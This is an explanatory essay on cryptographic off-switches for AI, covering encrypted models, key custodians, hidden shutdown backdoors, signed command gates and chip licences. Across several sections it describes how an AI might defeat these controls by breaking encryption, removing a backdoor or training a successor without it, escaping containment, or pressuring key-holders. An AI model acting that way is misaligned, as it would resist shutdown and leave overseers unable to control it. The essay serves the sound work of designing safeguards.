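# Cryptographic off-switches for AI and the failures they do not prevent

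## What an off-switch is and what a threat model is

An off-switch for an AI is any way for people to stop the AI from running. Journalists and legislators more often call it a kill switch. A cryptographic off-switch relies on cryptography, the mathematics behind secret messages and digital signatures, to resist tampering. To defeat the cryptography, an attacker would have to steal a key or solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a useful amount of time.

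The idea of an AI off-switch comes from heavy industry, where refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats those systems as the precedent. In the summer of 2026, members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026). Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that for AI such a switch is still "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

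### What it takes to run an AI, and where people can stop it

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, describes these as the numerical parameters that define how the model behaves. The weights are a very large file that does nothing until someone loads it onto specialised chips, usually in a data centre. The chips combine the weights with whatever a user types in and calculate an answer. Whoever has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs it, and so could stop it.

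Model weights can be copied like any other file, so one model can run on thousands of chips in several buildings at once. This is why there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. There are several places to intervene, and they differ in who controls them and how much else shuts down.

Cutting the **power** is the simplest off-switch. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. The difficulty is knowing which cables to unplug. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise rates shutdown as fairly straightforward when the AI is confined to data centres, and lists tracking down the hardware a rogue system is using among the capacities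 an authority would need.

Cutting **access** leaves the machines on. The operator can lock users out of the AI, or lock the AI out of the accounts it needs for its work. Axios describes a product of the second kind from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets a customer halt one request, one session, one agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself) or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. Governments can also order a company to cut access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut all foreign nationals off from its two newest models, which Lawfare names as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts that the order amounted to a global shutdown because Anthropic had no way to check nationality at scale. Lawfare reports that the government later reversed the order. A legal order was enough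 to cut access because a known company was running the models and complied. Cutting access also leaves the weights intact, so it can be reversed.

Chips could contain the off-switch. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip might require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none came. Related designs would make a chip's operation depend on a signed licence. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which is meant to address stolen and diverted chips, would put thousands of separate security blocks on every chip.

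If the operator stores the weights in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless at once, wherever the copies are. Companies already erase old disks and backups this way. But a chip ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so a copy already running in memory keeps running after the key is destroyed. Hedderich, who posted one of the proposals on online forums, would prevent this by keeping the AI encrypted even while it runs.

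**The model itself** is the last place for an off-switch. Its developers can train it to shut down when it receives a secret input. This amounts to a protective backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that only the right input triggers.

Feldgoise and colleagues add that every such intervention has an owner, the party with technical control over it, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. They also note that most interventions come in a narrow form and a blunt form, which causes more collateral damage. For example, an engineer can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Whoever orders a shutdown therefore has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them.

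It also matters what happens when nobody acts. If stopping the AI means pulling a plug, destroying a key or sending a shutdown command, it keeps running until someone does so. With Nitzberg's minute-by-minute signal, the machine stops if the signal doesn't arrive. OpenAI's emergency procedure falls between the two. A monitoring system alerts staff to an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, and the staff, according to Axios, must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

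### Threat models

Suppose a family installs a steel front door with an excellent lock. The door is worth the money against a stranger who tries door handles at night, but it makes no difference if the thief is a decorator the family lets in every day. A better lock wouldn't help either, because the family's mistake was about who the thief would be.

A threat model states what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what that adversary can do. Schneier (1997), in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, adds "for how long" and insists that the model cover the whole system, including the people who use it and how they use it. Schneier, a cryptographer, had seen too many products with good mathematics and no clear idea of the attacker. He gives the example of art thieves who cut through the walls of houses with a chain saw, which an alarm on the door or window would not detect. He also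 notes that insiders commit most of the fraud against commercial systems. A threat model also has to leave some threats out. EFF's *Threat model*, an entry in the digital-rights group's guide to self-defence against surveillance, points out that nobody can guard against every trick or adversary, so the point is to decide which threats to take seriously.

What an off-switch must do depends largely on the adversary. Feldgoise and colleagues compare a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an AI agent that has left its contained environment without its operator noticing. Blocking an internet address or an account may be enough to stop the criminal, but the escaped agent may require several broad measures at once, coordinated among the people who control them. As the decorator example illustrates, an AI also differs from a thief or a hostile state because it starts inside the building.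 Its operator gave it work to do, reads what it writes, and may have good reasons to want it to carry on.

### Encryption, keys and signatures

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can unscramble it. In the older, secret-key form, both parties use the same key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) compares this to having to meet every phone contact in person before the first call.

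In the 1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography, which removes the need to meet to share a secret key. Each person has two mathematically linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which its owner keeps, can decrypt it. Working out the private key from the public one would take longer than the age of the universe, though quantum computers may one day change this.

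Using the same method in reverse produces a digital signature. The sender computes a hash of the message, which is a short string of fixed length, and encrypts it with the private key. Finding a second message with the same hash is extremely difficult. The recipient uses the public key to recover the hash and compares it with a hash computed from the received message. If the two match, the message came from the holder of the private key and nobody altered it on the way.

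Digital signatures make a licence for a chip possible. The manufacturer can put the public key in every chip it sells, because someone who takes a chip apart and reads that key still cannot use it to forge a licence. Forging one requires the private key, which never has to leave the licensing authority.

### Splitting a key among several people

Giving the key to only one person is risky, because that person may lose it, sell it or die. Giving copies to several people protects against loss but makes theft easier. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a way to protect against both by dividing the key into n shares, so that any m of them recover it but m − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. Each person who holds a share is a custodian, and the number of shares needed, m out of n, is the quorum.

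For a quorum of two and a secret number, say 7, the method uses a sloping line that has height 7 at position zero, such as 7 + 3x. The first custodian gets the line's height at position 1, which is 10, the second gets its height at position 2, which is 13, and so on. Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One custodian alone has a single point, and lines through that point can cross position zero at any height. For a quorum of five, Shamir replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree four, which takes five points to determine. He also uses modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock face. This makes the secrecy exact, meaning that every possible key is equally likely to someone holding four shares.

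Physical locks are impractical for requiring several people to act together. Shamir cites a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. The cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

An off-switch depends on how many shares must be destroyed to make the key unrecoverable. If custodians destroy d of the n shares, n − d remain, and the key is lost once n − d is smaller than m, the number needed to recover it. They must therefore destroy at least n − m + 1 shares. With a quorum of 5 of 9, the key survives the loss of four shares but not five. The quorum and the number of shares to destroy are both five only by coincidence. Under a 3 of 9 rule, seven custodians would have to destroy their shares; under 8 of 9, two would be enough. Designers cannot make a key easy to use, hard to lose and quick to destroy,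 because m and n determine all three properties.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research ran an election in which three trustees each held a share of the key to the results, and all three shares were necessary. By the formula, losing one share was enough to make the results unreadable (3 − 3 + 1 = 1), and this happened when one trustee lost his. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), a post on Schneier's blog, reproduces the association's explanation. The association decided to hold the vote again, this time requiring only two of the three shares.

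The rule depends on two conditions. First, the shares must actually be destroyed. Shamir remarks that a share counts as deleted only when its holder has made it inaccessible even to himself, so a custodian who secretly keeps a photograph of a share has not destroyed it. Second, no copy of the whole key can survive elsewhere. Any device that assembles the key from the shares has to wipe its temporary copy afterwards, or the key will still exist even if the custodians burn all nine shares.

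### What cryptography can guarantee

If the mathematics is sound and the implementation is correct, nobody without the key can read what cryptography protects or forge a signature. This holds however clever the attacker is, which is why people hope cryptography could constrain an AI more capable than its makers. But Schneier observed that attackers rarely break practical cryptography through the mathematics, because other parts of a system are much easier to break. Three decades later, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review makes the same point, calling the use of cryptography "by no means a guarantee of security".

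The important limit for an off-switch is that cryptography can prevent people without a key from taking an action, but cannot make the people who have the key act, or act well. A valid signature on a licence proves that someone used the private key. It is no evidence that the signer understood the situation or was free to refuse. Splitting a key among nine custodians can ensure that four of them cannot reconstruct the key by themselves, but it does not affect whether five will destroy their shares when they should.

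An off-switch that nobody has broken can therefore still fail in four ways. The AI may already have done irreversible harm, meaning damage that stopping it does not undo. The people who hold the switch may be persuaded or threatened into not using it. Copies of the AI, or successors that it built or trained to pursue the same goals, may be running where the switch does not reach. And society may depend on the AI so much that stopping it would seriously harm the people who rely on it.

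*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a visit to the British Foreign Office, where officials had asked that question, already covers all four of these worries under headings such as rapidity, dependence and expansionism. When Hedderich published the encrypted design as *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, one reader replied that "the shutdown switch was never the weak part" and listed ways around it, most of which did not involve breaking the encryption. Hedderich agreed that humans are the weakest link, but defended the scheme as a marginal improvement on a physical switch and said it would also make the AI harder to steal. Both sides accept that an intact switch can fail, but they disagree about how much those failures matter and therefore about how useful an unbreakable switch would be.

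## The case for encrypting the AI or hiding a shutdown command in it

Cryptography appeals to people who worry about very capable AI because cleverness doesn't help anyone guess a random number. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) calculate that finding one 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years, even with a 128-core processor for each of the world's 8 billion people. Researchers have proposed three ways of using that difficulty to control an AI: encrypting the whole AI, hiding a shutdown command in its weights, and checking every command it sends to a machine.

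### Running the AI under encryption

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagines an AI called Hal that can improve itself and would probably destroy the world if anyone ran it without safeguards. Hal might also be clever enough to design a safe AI, so its owners would like to run it for a few hours. Keeping Hal off the internet may not be enough to contain it, because any computer gives off heat and radio waves, and Christiano thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those.

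Christiano proposed running Hal under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on data it cannot read. For example, someone who wants a stranger to add 7 and 8 without learning either number can add a secret number to each, say 20 and 35, and hand over 27 and 43. The stranger returns the total, 70, and the person subtracts 55, the sum of the secret numbers, to get 15. This method only works for addition, but a scheme that handles both addition and multiplication can run any program. Craig Gentry had found the first such scheme shortly before Christiano wrote. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

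In Christiano's procedure, the owners encrypt Hal's code and the data it needs with a public key, and keep the private key well away from the machine. The machine runs Hal in encrypted form, so Hal's output is also encrypted. After a while the owners delete Hal. The machine then tests, without decrypting the output, whether it contains the code of a provably safe AI. The owners decrypt only the result of this test, a single bit. If the result is no, they do nothing further. If it is yes, the machine runs the new AI under encryption and the owners decrypt only that AI's message.

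Christiano argues that Hal could have no detectable effect on the world while it runs, because any such effect would break the encryption. With good encryption, nobody without the private key can tell in a practical amount of time which of two equally long messages, or programs, an encrypted file contains. Suppose the owners encrypt Hal and a chess program padded to the same length, and run each for the same number of steps. If Hal could make the machine emit an unusual radio signal, anyone with a receiver would have a practical way to tell the two encrypted files apart, which would break the encryption. So if nobody can break the encryption, there is no such signal, and no other difference that an observer could detect. The machine carries out the same operations in the same order whichever program is inside, on numbers that look random either way.

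The argument holds however intelligent or malicious Hal is, provided the encryption holds and Hal stays isolated from the private key. Christiano points out that this isolation is hard to guarantee completely, because the owners have to use the key at some point and the computer that uses it may leak traces of it as radiation. He suggests using the key on a quantum computer, or shredding it to get a formal proof of security.

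The argument also doesn't cover whatever the owners decide to decrypt. One reader replied that people would probably learn to build a safe AI themselves before they could verify one handed to them by a hostile superintelligence. Christiano disagreed about the order but accepted that the weak point was the safety test, not the quarantine. He also described a more modest use, in which the owners ask for the solution to a problem with exactly one right answer and decrypt it only if an automatic check confirms it. If a problem has several right answers, the AI can influence people by choosing among them.

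The box is safe by default as an off-switch because the AI's output stays unreadable until someone decrypts it. Owners who are unsure don't have to do anything. But an AI that can deliver only a few checked answers is of little use for ordinary work.

### Custodians who can destroy the key

Hedderich's *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* applies the same kind of encryption to an AI in regular use. The developers train the AI under encryption from the start, so its weights never make sense without the key. They split the key among custodians, and a quorum has to combine its shares whenever someone sends the AI a question or reads an answer. The custodians monitor its inputs and outputs, and if they see bad behaviour, they destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible. The machine may keep running, but the AI can no longer understand the world or act on it intelligibly.

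Any device that combined the shares would briefly hold a copy of the whole key. Hedderich would avoid this with program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same results but hides how it works. He specifies indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can tell in a practical amount of time which of them an obfuscated version came from. Custodians would feed their shares to an obfuscated program that decrypts internally, so the key would never be exposed.

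The design has to withstand a malicious AI, thieves, and dishonest custodians too few to form a quorum. It clearly protects against thieves better than a switch on the server-room wall, because a stolen copy of the AI is useless without the shares. Hedderich adds that the custodians can be anonymous, so anyone who wants to threaten them must first find them, while people who turn physical keys in a server room reveal who they are. He also suggests nesting several layers of encryption that rely on different mathematics. An AI that broke out of one layer would find itself in another, and might not be able to tell that layer from the real world. He would also keep the physical switch.

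Hedderich listed nine limitations of his own proposal. Three concern the cryptography. Someone might break the obfuscation and steal enough shares, the AI might break the encryption, and nobody knows how intelligent an AI would have to be to do that, which makes it hard to keep one below the threshold. Three more are practical. The system would require so much computation that the AI could not compete with ordinary ones, every question and answer would have to pass through the custodians, and adding shares would make the system more secure but harder to use. The last three concern judgment. Someone has to choose the custodians and decide what counts as bad behaviour, and the custodians have to foresee the real-world effects of the AI's answers.

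The problems of judgment matter more here than in Christiano's box, because his proof covers only the AI's side effects. Hedderich's AI would talk with people all day, and encryption does not limit how an answer affects the person who reads it. Critics therefore think the design strengthens the wrong part of the system.

### What encrypted computation costs

Encrypted language models already exist, but they are very slow. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 systems that run language models under a form of homomorphic encryption suited to approximate arithmetic. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Encryption made them roughly 10,000 times slower. At that rate, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take more than a day. Only a fifth of the implementations both ran an unmodified standard model and kept the whole prompt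 encrypted.

Hedderich's design would be even slower than these figures suggest, because most work in the field encrypts only the customer's query. In *EncryptedLLM*, for example, a customer encrypts a query so that the cloud company cannot read it, and the company runs its own unencrypted model on it. Hedderich also needs to encrypt the model's weights, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one. He also wants to train the AI under encryption. If training slowed by the same factor of 10,000, a three-month training run would take 2,500 years.

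Obfuscation is further from practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) says that cryptographers have good reason to believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, but that the known constructions are much too inefficient to use.

Homomorphic encryption may still get faster. Al Badawi and colleagues note that recent surveys had judged it unable to handle some of the steps in a modern neural network, and that the 20 systems have since handled them. Long waits might also be acceptable for Christiano's purpose, where the owners ask one very important question, but not for an AI that has to compete for customers.

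### Splitting the AI among three computers

A 2026 proposal would replace homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, in which several computers run a program together but each holds only a share of every number in it.

The shares work like Shamir's. Here too, the line 7 + 3x can hide the number 7, with heights 10, 13 and 16 at positions 1, 2 and 3. The line 8 + 2x can hide the number 8, with heights 10, 12 and 14. Three computers each get the two heights at a different position. To add the hidden numbers, each computer adds its own two heights, which gives 20, 25 and 30. These points lie on a line that crosses position zero at 15, the correct sum, although no computer has held 7, 8 or 15.

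To multiply, each computer multiplies its pair, which gives 100, 156 and 224. These points lie on a curve that crosses position zero at 56, the correct product. The curve takes three points to determine, while a line takes only two, so the computers have to exchange some disguised numbers to get back to a line before they continue. A real system does all this in modular arithmetic, as in Shamir's scheme.

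As with Shamir's shares, the secrecy doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard, so unlimited intelligence and computing power wouldn't help anyone who has only one share. The method is also much faster than homomorphic encryption. In a demonstration, a program that applies simple rules to a grid of cells ran only three times slower than without protection.

Multi-party computation would also make a convenient off-switch. Multiplication needs all three computers, so any one operator could halt the AI by unplugging their machine. Any two shares are enough to restore the AI, so two operators would have to destroy their shares to make it unrecoverable.

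But any two operators who pool their shares can read everything, as can anyone who breaks into two of the machines. The proposal therefore recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart and shielding them, so that they can't leak information to each other. Distance slows the work because the computers have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications, and a large language model needs far more rounds than the grids in the demonstration. As with Christiano's box, the protection ends once someone reads the output.

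### Whether an AI could break the encryption

AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model attacked HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours and for about $100,000, the model found an unnoticed symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses, which halved the effective key length. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, few enough for an ordinary computer. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to break. The model also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher, 200 to 800 times faster, but the full cipher is unaffected.

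At the end of November, Anthropic published further results from an internal Claude model, about the lattice standards that are replacing older encryption on the internet. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the model found a new attack for a quantum computer, but the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, too many for any machine. A review panel of cryptographers found no new attack for conventional computers and no improvement against simpler, less structured lattices. Three accompanying papers support the security of lattice encryption.

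This matters for the encrypted AI because homomorphic encryption also relies on lattices, and the faster schemes use structured ones. A cautious designer could switch to less structured lattices, but that would make an already slow system slower. The panel also advised organisations to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that breaking one scheme does not remove all the protection. Hedderich's nested layers follow the same principle.

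The well-studied cryptographic systems have held so far, but HAWK, a newer one, turned out to be much weaker than experts thought when Claude found a shortcut for attacking it. Wang and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. Anyone who encrypts an AI for safety has to assume that no such shortcut exists, and that assumption becomes riskier as the AI inside becomes more capable. Multi-party computation avoids this assumption but requires trusting the people who run the computers.

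### A shutdown command hidden in the weights

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, suggests a way to use cryptography that lets the AI run at its normal speed and doesn't require anyone to approve its answers. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, he imagines developers training a model to shut itself off when given a secret codeword, which they would use if it ever started killing people. Cryptography would hide this behaviour from the model itself so well that, even with full access to its weights, it would need an astronomical amount of time to find the codeword.

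Aaronson's idea uses for safety a technique that researchers had studied as an attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. The bank tests the model and finds nothing wrong. In Aaronson's version, the developers plant the backdoor, and the AI, like the bank, is supposed to be unable to find it.

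Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of construction. One, which works with any model, adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and overrides the normal output if it finds one. Someone who can only try inputs and look at the outputs cannot find one that triggers the backdoor without forging a signature. Two features would suit a failsafe. A person who has seen earlier commands cannot forge one for a new input, so operators could hold a drill without enabling outsiders to write their own commands. The backdoor also survives the usual kind of further training. But someone who can read the model's code, as the adversary in Aaronson's scenario can, may notice the extra component.

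The other construction stays hidden even from someone who reads every weight, but Goldwasser and colleagues could prove this only for very simple networks. These have one layer of artificial neurons between input and output, with random weights leading into that layer. Normally the trainer draws these weights from a bell curve, which in many dimensions looks like a fuzzy ball. To plant the backdoor, the trainer draws them from a distribution that looks the same except along one secret direction, where the ball separates into thin slices. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* calls these "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows the direction can change the network's output. Finding it without being told is as hard as solving certain lattice problems.

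Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of their weights, which could erase a pattern hidden in the starting values. Other researchers have used obfuscation to extend the result to language models, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that obfuscation is still impractical.

Aaronson also mentions that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had found technical problems in the 2022 paper. Bogdanov and colleagues, who include Vafa, explain one of them. They score a backdoor by comparing what the key-holder can do with what the best outsider can do in a practical amount of time. A score above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage. The pancake construction scores below 1, so an outsider can manipulate the network more effectively than the key-holder. A failsafe with the same flaw would give its operators no special control.

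Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction avoids this flaw and works in some deep networks. The key's advantage grows exponentially with how much the first layer compresses the input. The backdoor is also better hidden, because the backdoored weights have nearly the same distribution as weights without a backdoor, so nobody can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. However, the first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers must satisfy strict conditions. The backdoor lets the key-holder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. A developer could use that to prove who trained a model, but it is far from the shutdown command Aaronson wants.

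*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the obvious way to install the command, training the model on examples with and without it, cannot give cryptographic protection. If the training teaches the model which inputs count as commands, anyone with as many examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the training fails and the command doesn't work. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A defender could reconstruct the secrets that were easy enough to install, and backdoors with cryptographically hard secrets worked no better than chance.

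Kaneko's theorem doesn't show that an AI would find its own shutdown command, because the proof assumes the defender has labelled examples, which developers could keep secret. But the protection would then depend on nobody leaking the examples. To get a mathematical guarantee, developers would have to put the command into the model another way, such as by writing it directly into the weights or choosing the random numbers used in training.

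Aaronson thinks a more fundamental problem is that a backdoor nobody can detect may still be removable. An AI that cannot find the backdoor might still stop it from working, or train a successor without it. Keeping the backdoor's existence secret would not help for long, since a capable AI may well have read the published proposals.

Research on protecting customers like the bank supports his point. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that for some tasks a backdoor can be weakened or removed without being detected. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, compared this approach to hand sanitizer, since people can clean their hands without knowing whether they are dirty. This helps the bank, but it also means that a failsafe built as a backdoor could be removed without being found. Aaronson leaves open the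 problem of defining a backdoor that a model could remove only by giving up capabilities that are useful to it.

### A gate on every command

Wang and colleagues control the AI's access to machines and leave the AI itself unchanged. In their main example, a self-driving car, transport experts write safety rules, such as a maximum steering angle that depends on the car's speed. An authorised official then uses an otherwise offline computer to sign the rules with a private key that never leaves a small hardware device. The system can also require signatures from m of n officials.

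The AI has no direct connection to the steering or brakes. It sends each command to a rule enforcement module, a small program on separate hardware that loads only rules with a valid signature. The module compares the command with the rules and the current state of the car. It then passes the command on, replaces it with a safe alternative (which may be to do nothing), or requests a new command from the AI. A security chip checks that nobody has altered the module or the operating system beneath it.

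Wang and colleagues assume an extreme adversary: an AI with infinite intelligence that knows every detail of the system and aims to cause a catastrophe. Their best argument for the gate is speed. A person needs at least a tenth of a second to begin to react, and a processor can carry out hundreds of millions of instructions in that time. The gate can block a dangerous command before it takes effect, without a person having to notice the danger or decide to act. Unlike the encrypted designs and the hidden codeword, it can also block one command while the AI continues its other work.

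The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The AI and the machine it controls must run on separate devices. The AI must attack only through software and networks, and not, for example, by using a robot to solder a new connection to the brakes. People must be able to write rules that, if fully enforced, keep the machine from threatening society. An operator can build a system to satisfy the first assumption and can partly satisfy the second by guarding the hardware, but the third is much harder to establish.

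Wang and colleagues don't try to establish that the rules are complete, which they regard as a matter for governance and outside the scope of their work. Their formal proof assumes that there is a set of rules under which every command, after correction by the module, is acceptable in every state of the machine. They then use the properties of digital signatures to show that the module runs those rules and no others. It follows immediately that every command reaching the machine is acceptable. So the proof shows that the AI can't tamper with the rules, but it assumes that an adequate set exists and, without stating this as a premise, that the officials signed such a set.

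Wang and colleagues make a milder assumption in their prose, where they say the rules need to cover only current and near-future risks because officials can sign new rules later. That is reasonable for dangers that give some warning, but it doesn't help with the first accident of a kind nobody foresaw.

The experiments don't test the assumption either. Wang and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, plan routes across 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 grid maps. Without the gate, the model succeeded in 90%, 70% and 10% of trials, respectively. With the gate rejecting every illegal move, it succeeded in all of them. The only rule was to stay on the road, and the map showed which squares were road, so nobody had to work out what a safe rule would be.

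Real driving is harder, though perhaps manageable. A limit on steering angle prevents the car from rolling over, but it might also prevent a sharp swerve that would save a pedestrian. Doing nothing in response to a bad command is safe in a parked car but not at 100 kilometres an hour. Still, a car has few controls, sensors can measure most of what matters, and engineers can learn from a century of accidents. Many industrial machines share these advantages and already have automatic safety systems of this kind.

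The rules would be much less clear for an AI that writes software, gives advice or manages money. A limit on the size of each payment will not stop a hundred small payments from emptying an account, unless someone thought to limit the running total too. No simple formula separates a helpful email from a manipulative one. Aaronson raises the same difficulty about a different plan, in which a weak but trustworthy checker would use mathematical proof to keep a powerful AI truthful. Someone would first have to define mathematically what it means for an AI to be nice and do what people want. "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?" Aaronson asks. For a general-purpose AI, judging whether a command is acceptable can take as much understanding as producing it, and a module simple enough to verify completely won't have that understanding.

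## The case for off-switches in chips, aimed at states and thieves

A lock on a chip only has to check whether someone with the right key has approved the chip's use, which cryptography does well. It doesn't have to determine whether each command is safe, as a gate on an AI's commands does. The adversary is also easier to describe, because smugglers, thieves and governments that break an agreement all want to run chips without permission.

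Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but a legal restriction has little force once a chip belongs to someone who ignores it, while a lock built into the chip would still be there.

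### Thousands of locks on each chip

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of policing AI chips and identifies James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* as having the most detailed design for an off-switch. Petrie notes that nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a stolen chip, because the thief can shield it and keep it offline. The chip therefore has to stop by itself unless it keeps receiving permission to run, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of a pedal.

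Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which work independently. Every block controls some simple but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as a piece of the addition circuitry or a junction that routes data left or right. It also keeps a counter, the usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Filling the counter takes several steps:

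1. The block generates a 128-bit random number.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to a licensing authority, which might be a national regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its private key. The result is a licence for that block.
4. The block checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
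5. Each operation the block performs uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

A chip that can't add properly or send data to the right place produces wrong results, so it is useless even if most of its circuits still work.

The random number prevents owners from reusing old licences. Without it, the authority would have to sign some standard message, such as an instruction to add a day's allowance. An owner could record that signed message once and feed it to the chip every day, because the signature would always be valid. The block instead accepts only a signature on the random number it has just generated. Petrie calculates that even if the authority had already issued 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching any of them would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

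Petrie relies on many redundant security blocks on each chip to resist physical tampering. An attacker usually has to succeed only once against a computer system, but here has to disable one block after another without breaking the chip. A well-equipped laboratory can rewire a circuit with a beam of ions, but the features on recent chips are smaller than most of these tools can resolve, and the security transistors would sit beside ones the thief needs intact. Suppose a skilled technician could disable a block without damage 99.9% of the time. The chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks on one chip would be about 1 in 22,000. Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a laboratory that unlocks a handful has not defeated the design.

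That calculation assumes the technician has to attack each block separately. Redundancy gives no protection against a method that works on all of them at once, such as stealing the signing key, finding a flaw in the shared circuit, or making a breakthrough against the signature scheme. Claude's attack on HAWK shows that such breakthroughs happen, at least against newer schemes. Petrie would therefore put several kinds of block on each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none. A block without cryptography would store a long list of secret random bits, and the authority would prove its identity by supplying the bits the block requests. Petrie would also require a quorum to use the signing key, and give different batches of chips different keys.

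The blocks would take up little space. A circuit that checks signatures needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks each block would need more than 40,000 to include the protections against eavesdropping and electrical interference that smartcards need. Even blocks five times as large would use 2.5% of the chip.

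Petrie gives no price. The development time is probably a larger drawback, since Ansari found no working prototype of an embedded off-switch. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip controls in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. Chips already in data centres would never have the blocks.

### Operating licences and agreements between states

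In January 2024, more than a year before Petrie's paper, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed a simpler lock in *Secure, Governable Chips*. Every high-performance data-centre chip would have a single hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's built-in software is up to date and, where the rules require it, that the chip has a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would block the chip.

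CNAS compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Much of the hardware already exists, and iPhones use similar mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications. Ansari also describes a RAND Corporation scheme in which an expired licence would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance, and notes that Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

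Licences would let a government act after a sale. It could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, or of an owner who won't submit to a legally required inspection. CNAS argues that the United States could then replace broad export bans with narrower ones, so that its chip companies would lose fewer customers.

How strong the lock has to be depends on who attacks it. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and Ansari makes a similar division by type of attacker. A company trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for software flaws, which existing defences can largely handle. A well-funded criminal group could attack some chips physically. A state could take chips apart in a specialist laboratory, but not thousands of them. The greater danger from a state is that it might plant a flaw during design or manufacture, which would break the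 lock on every chip in a production run.

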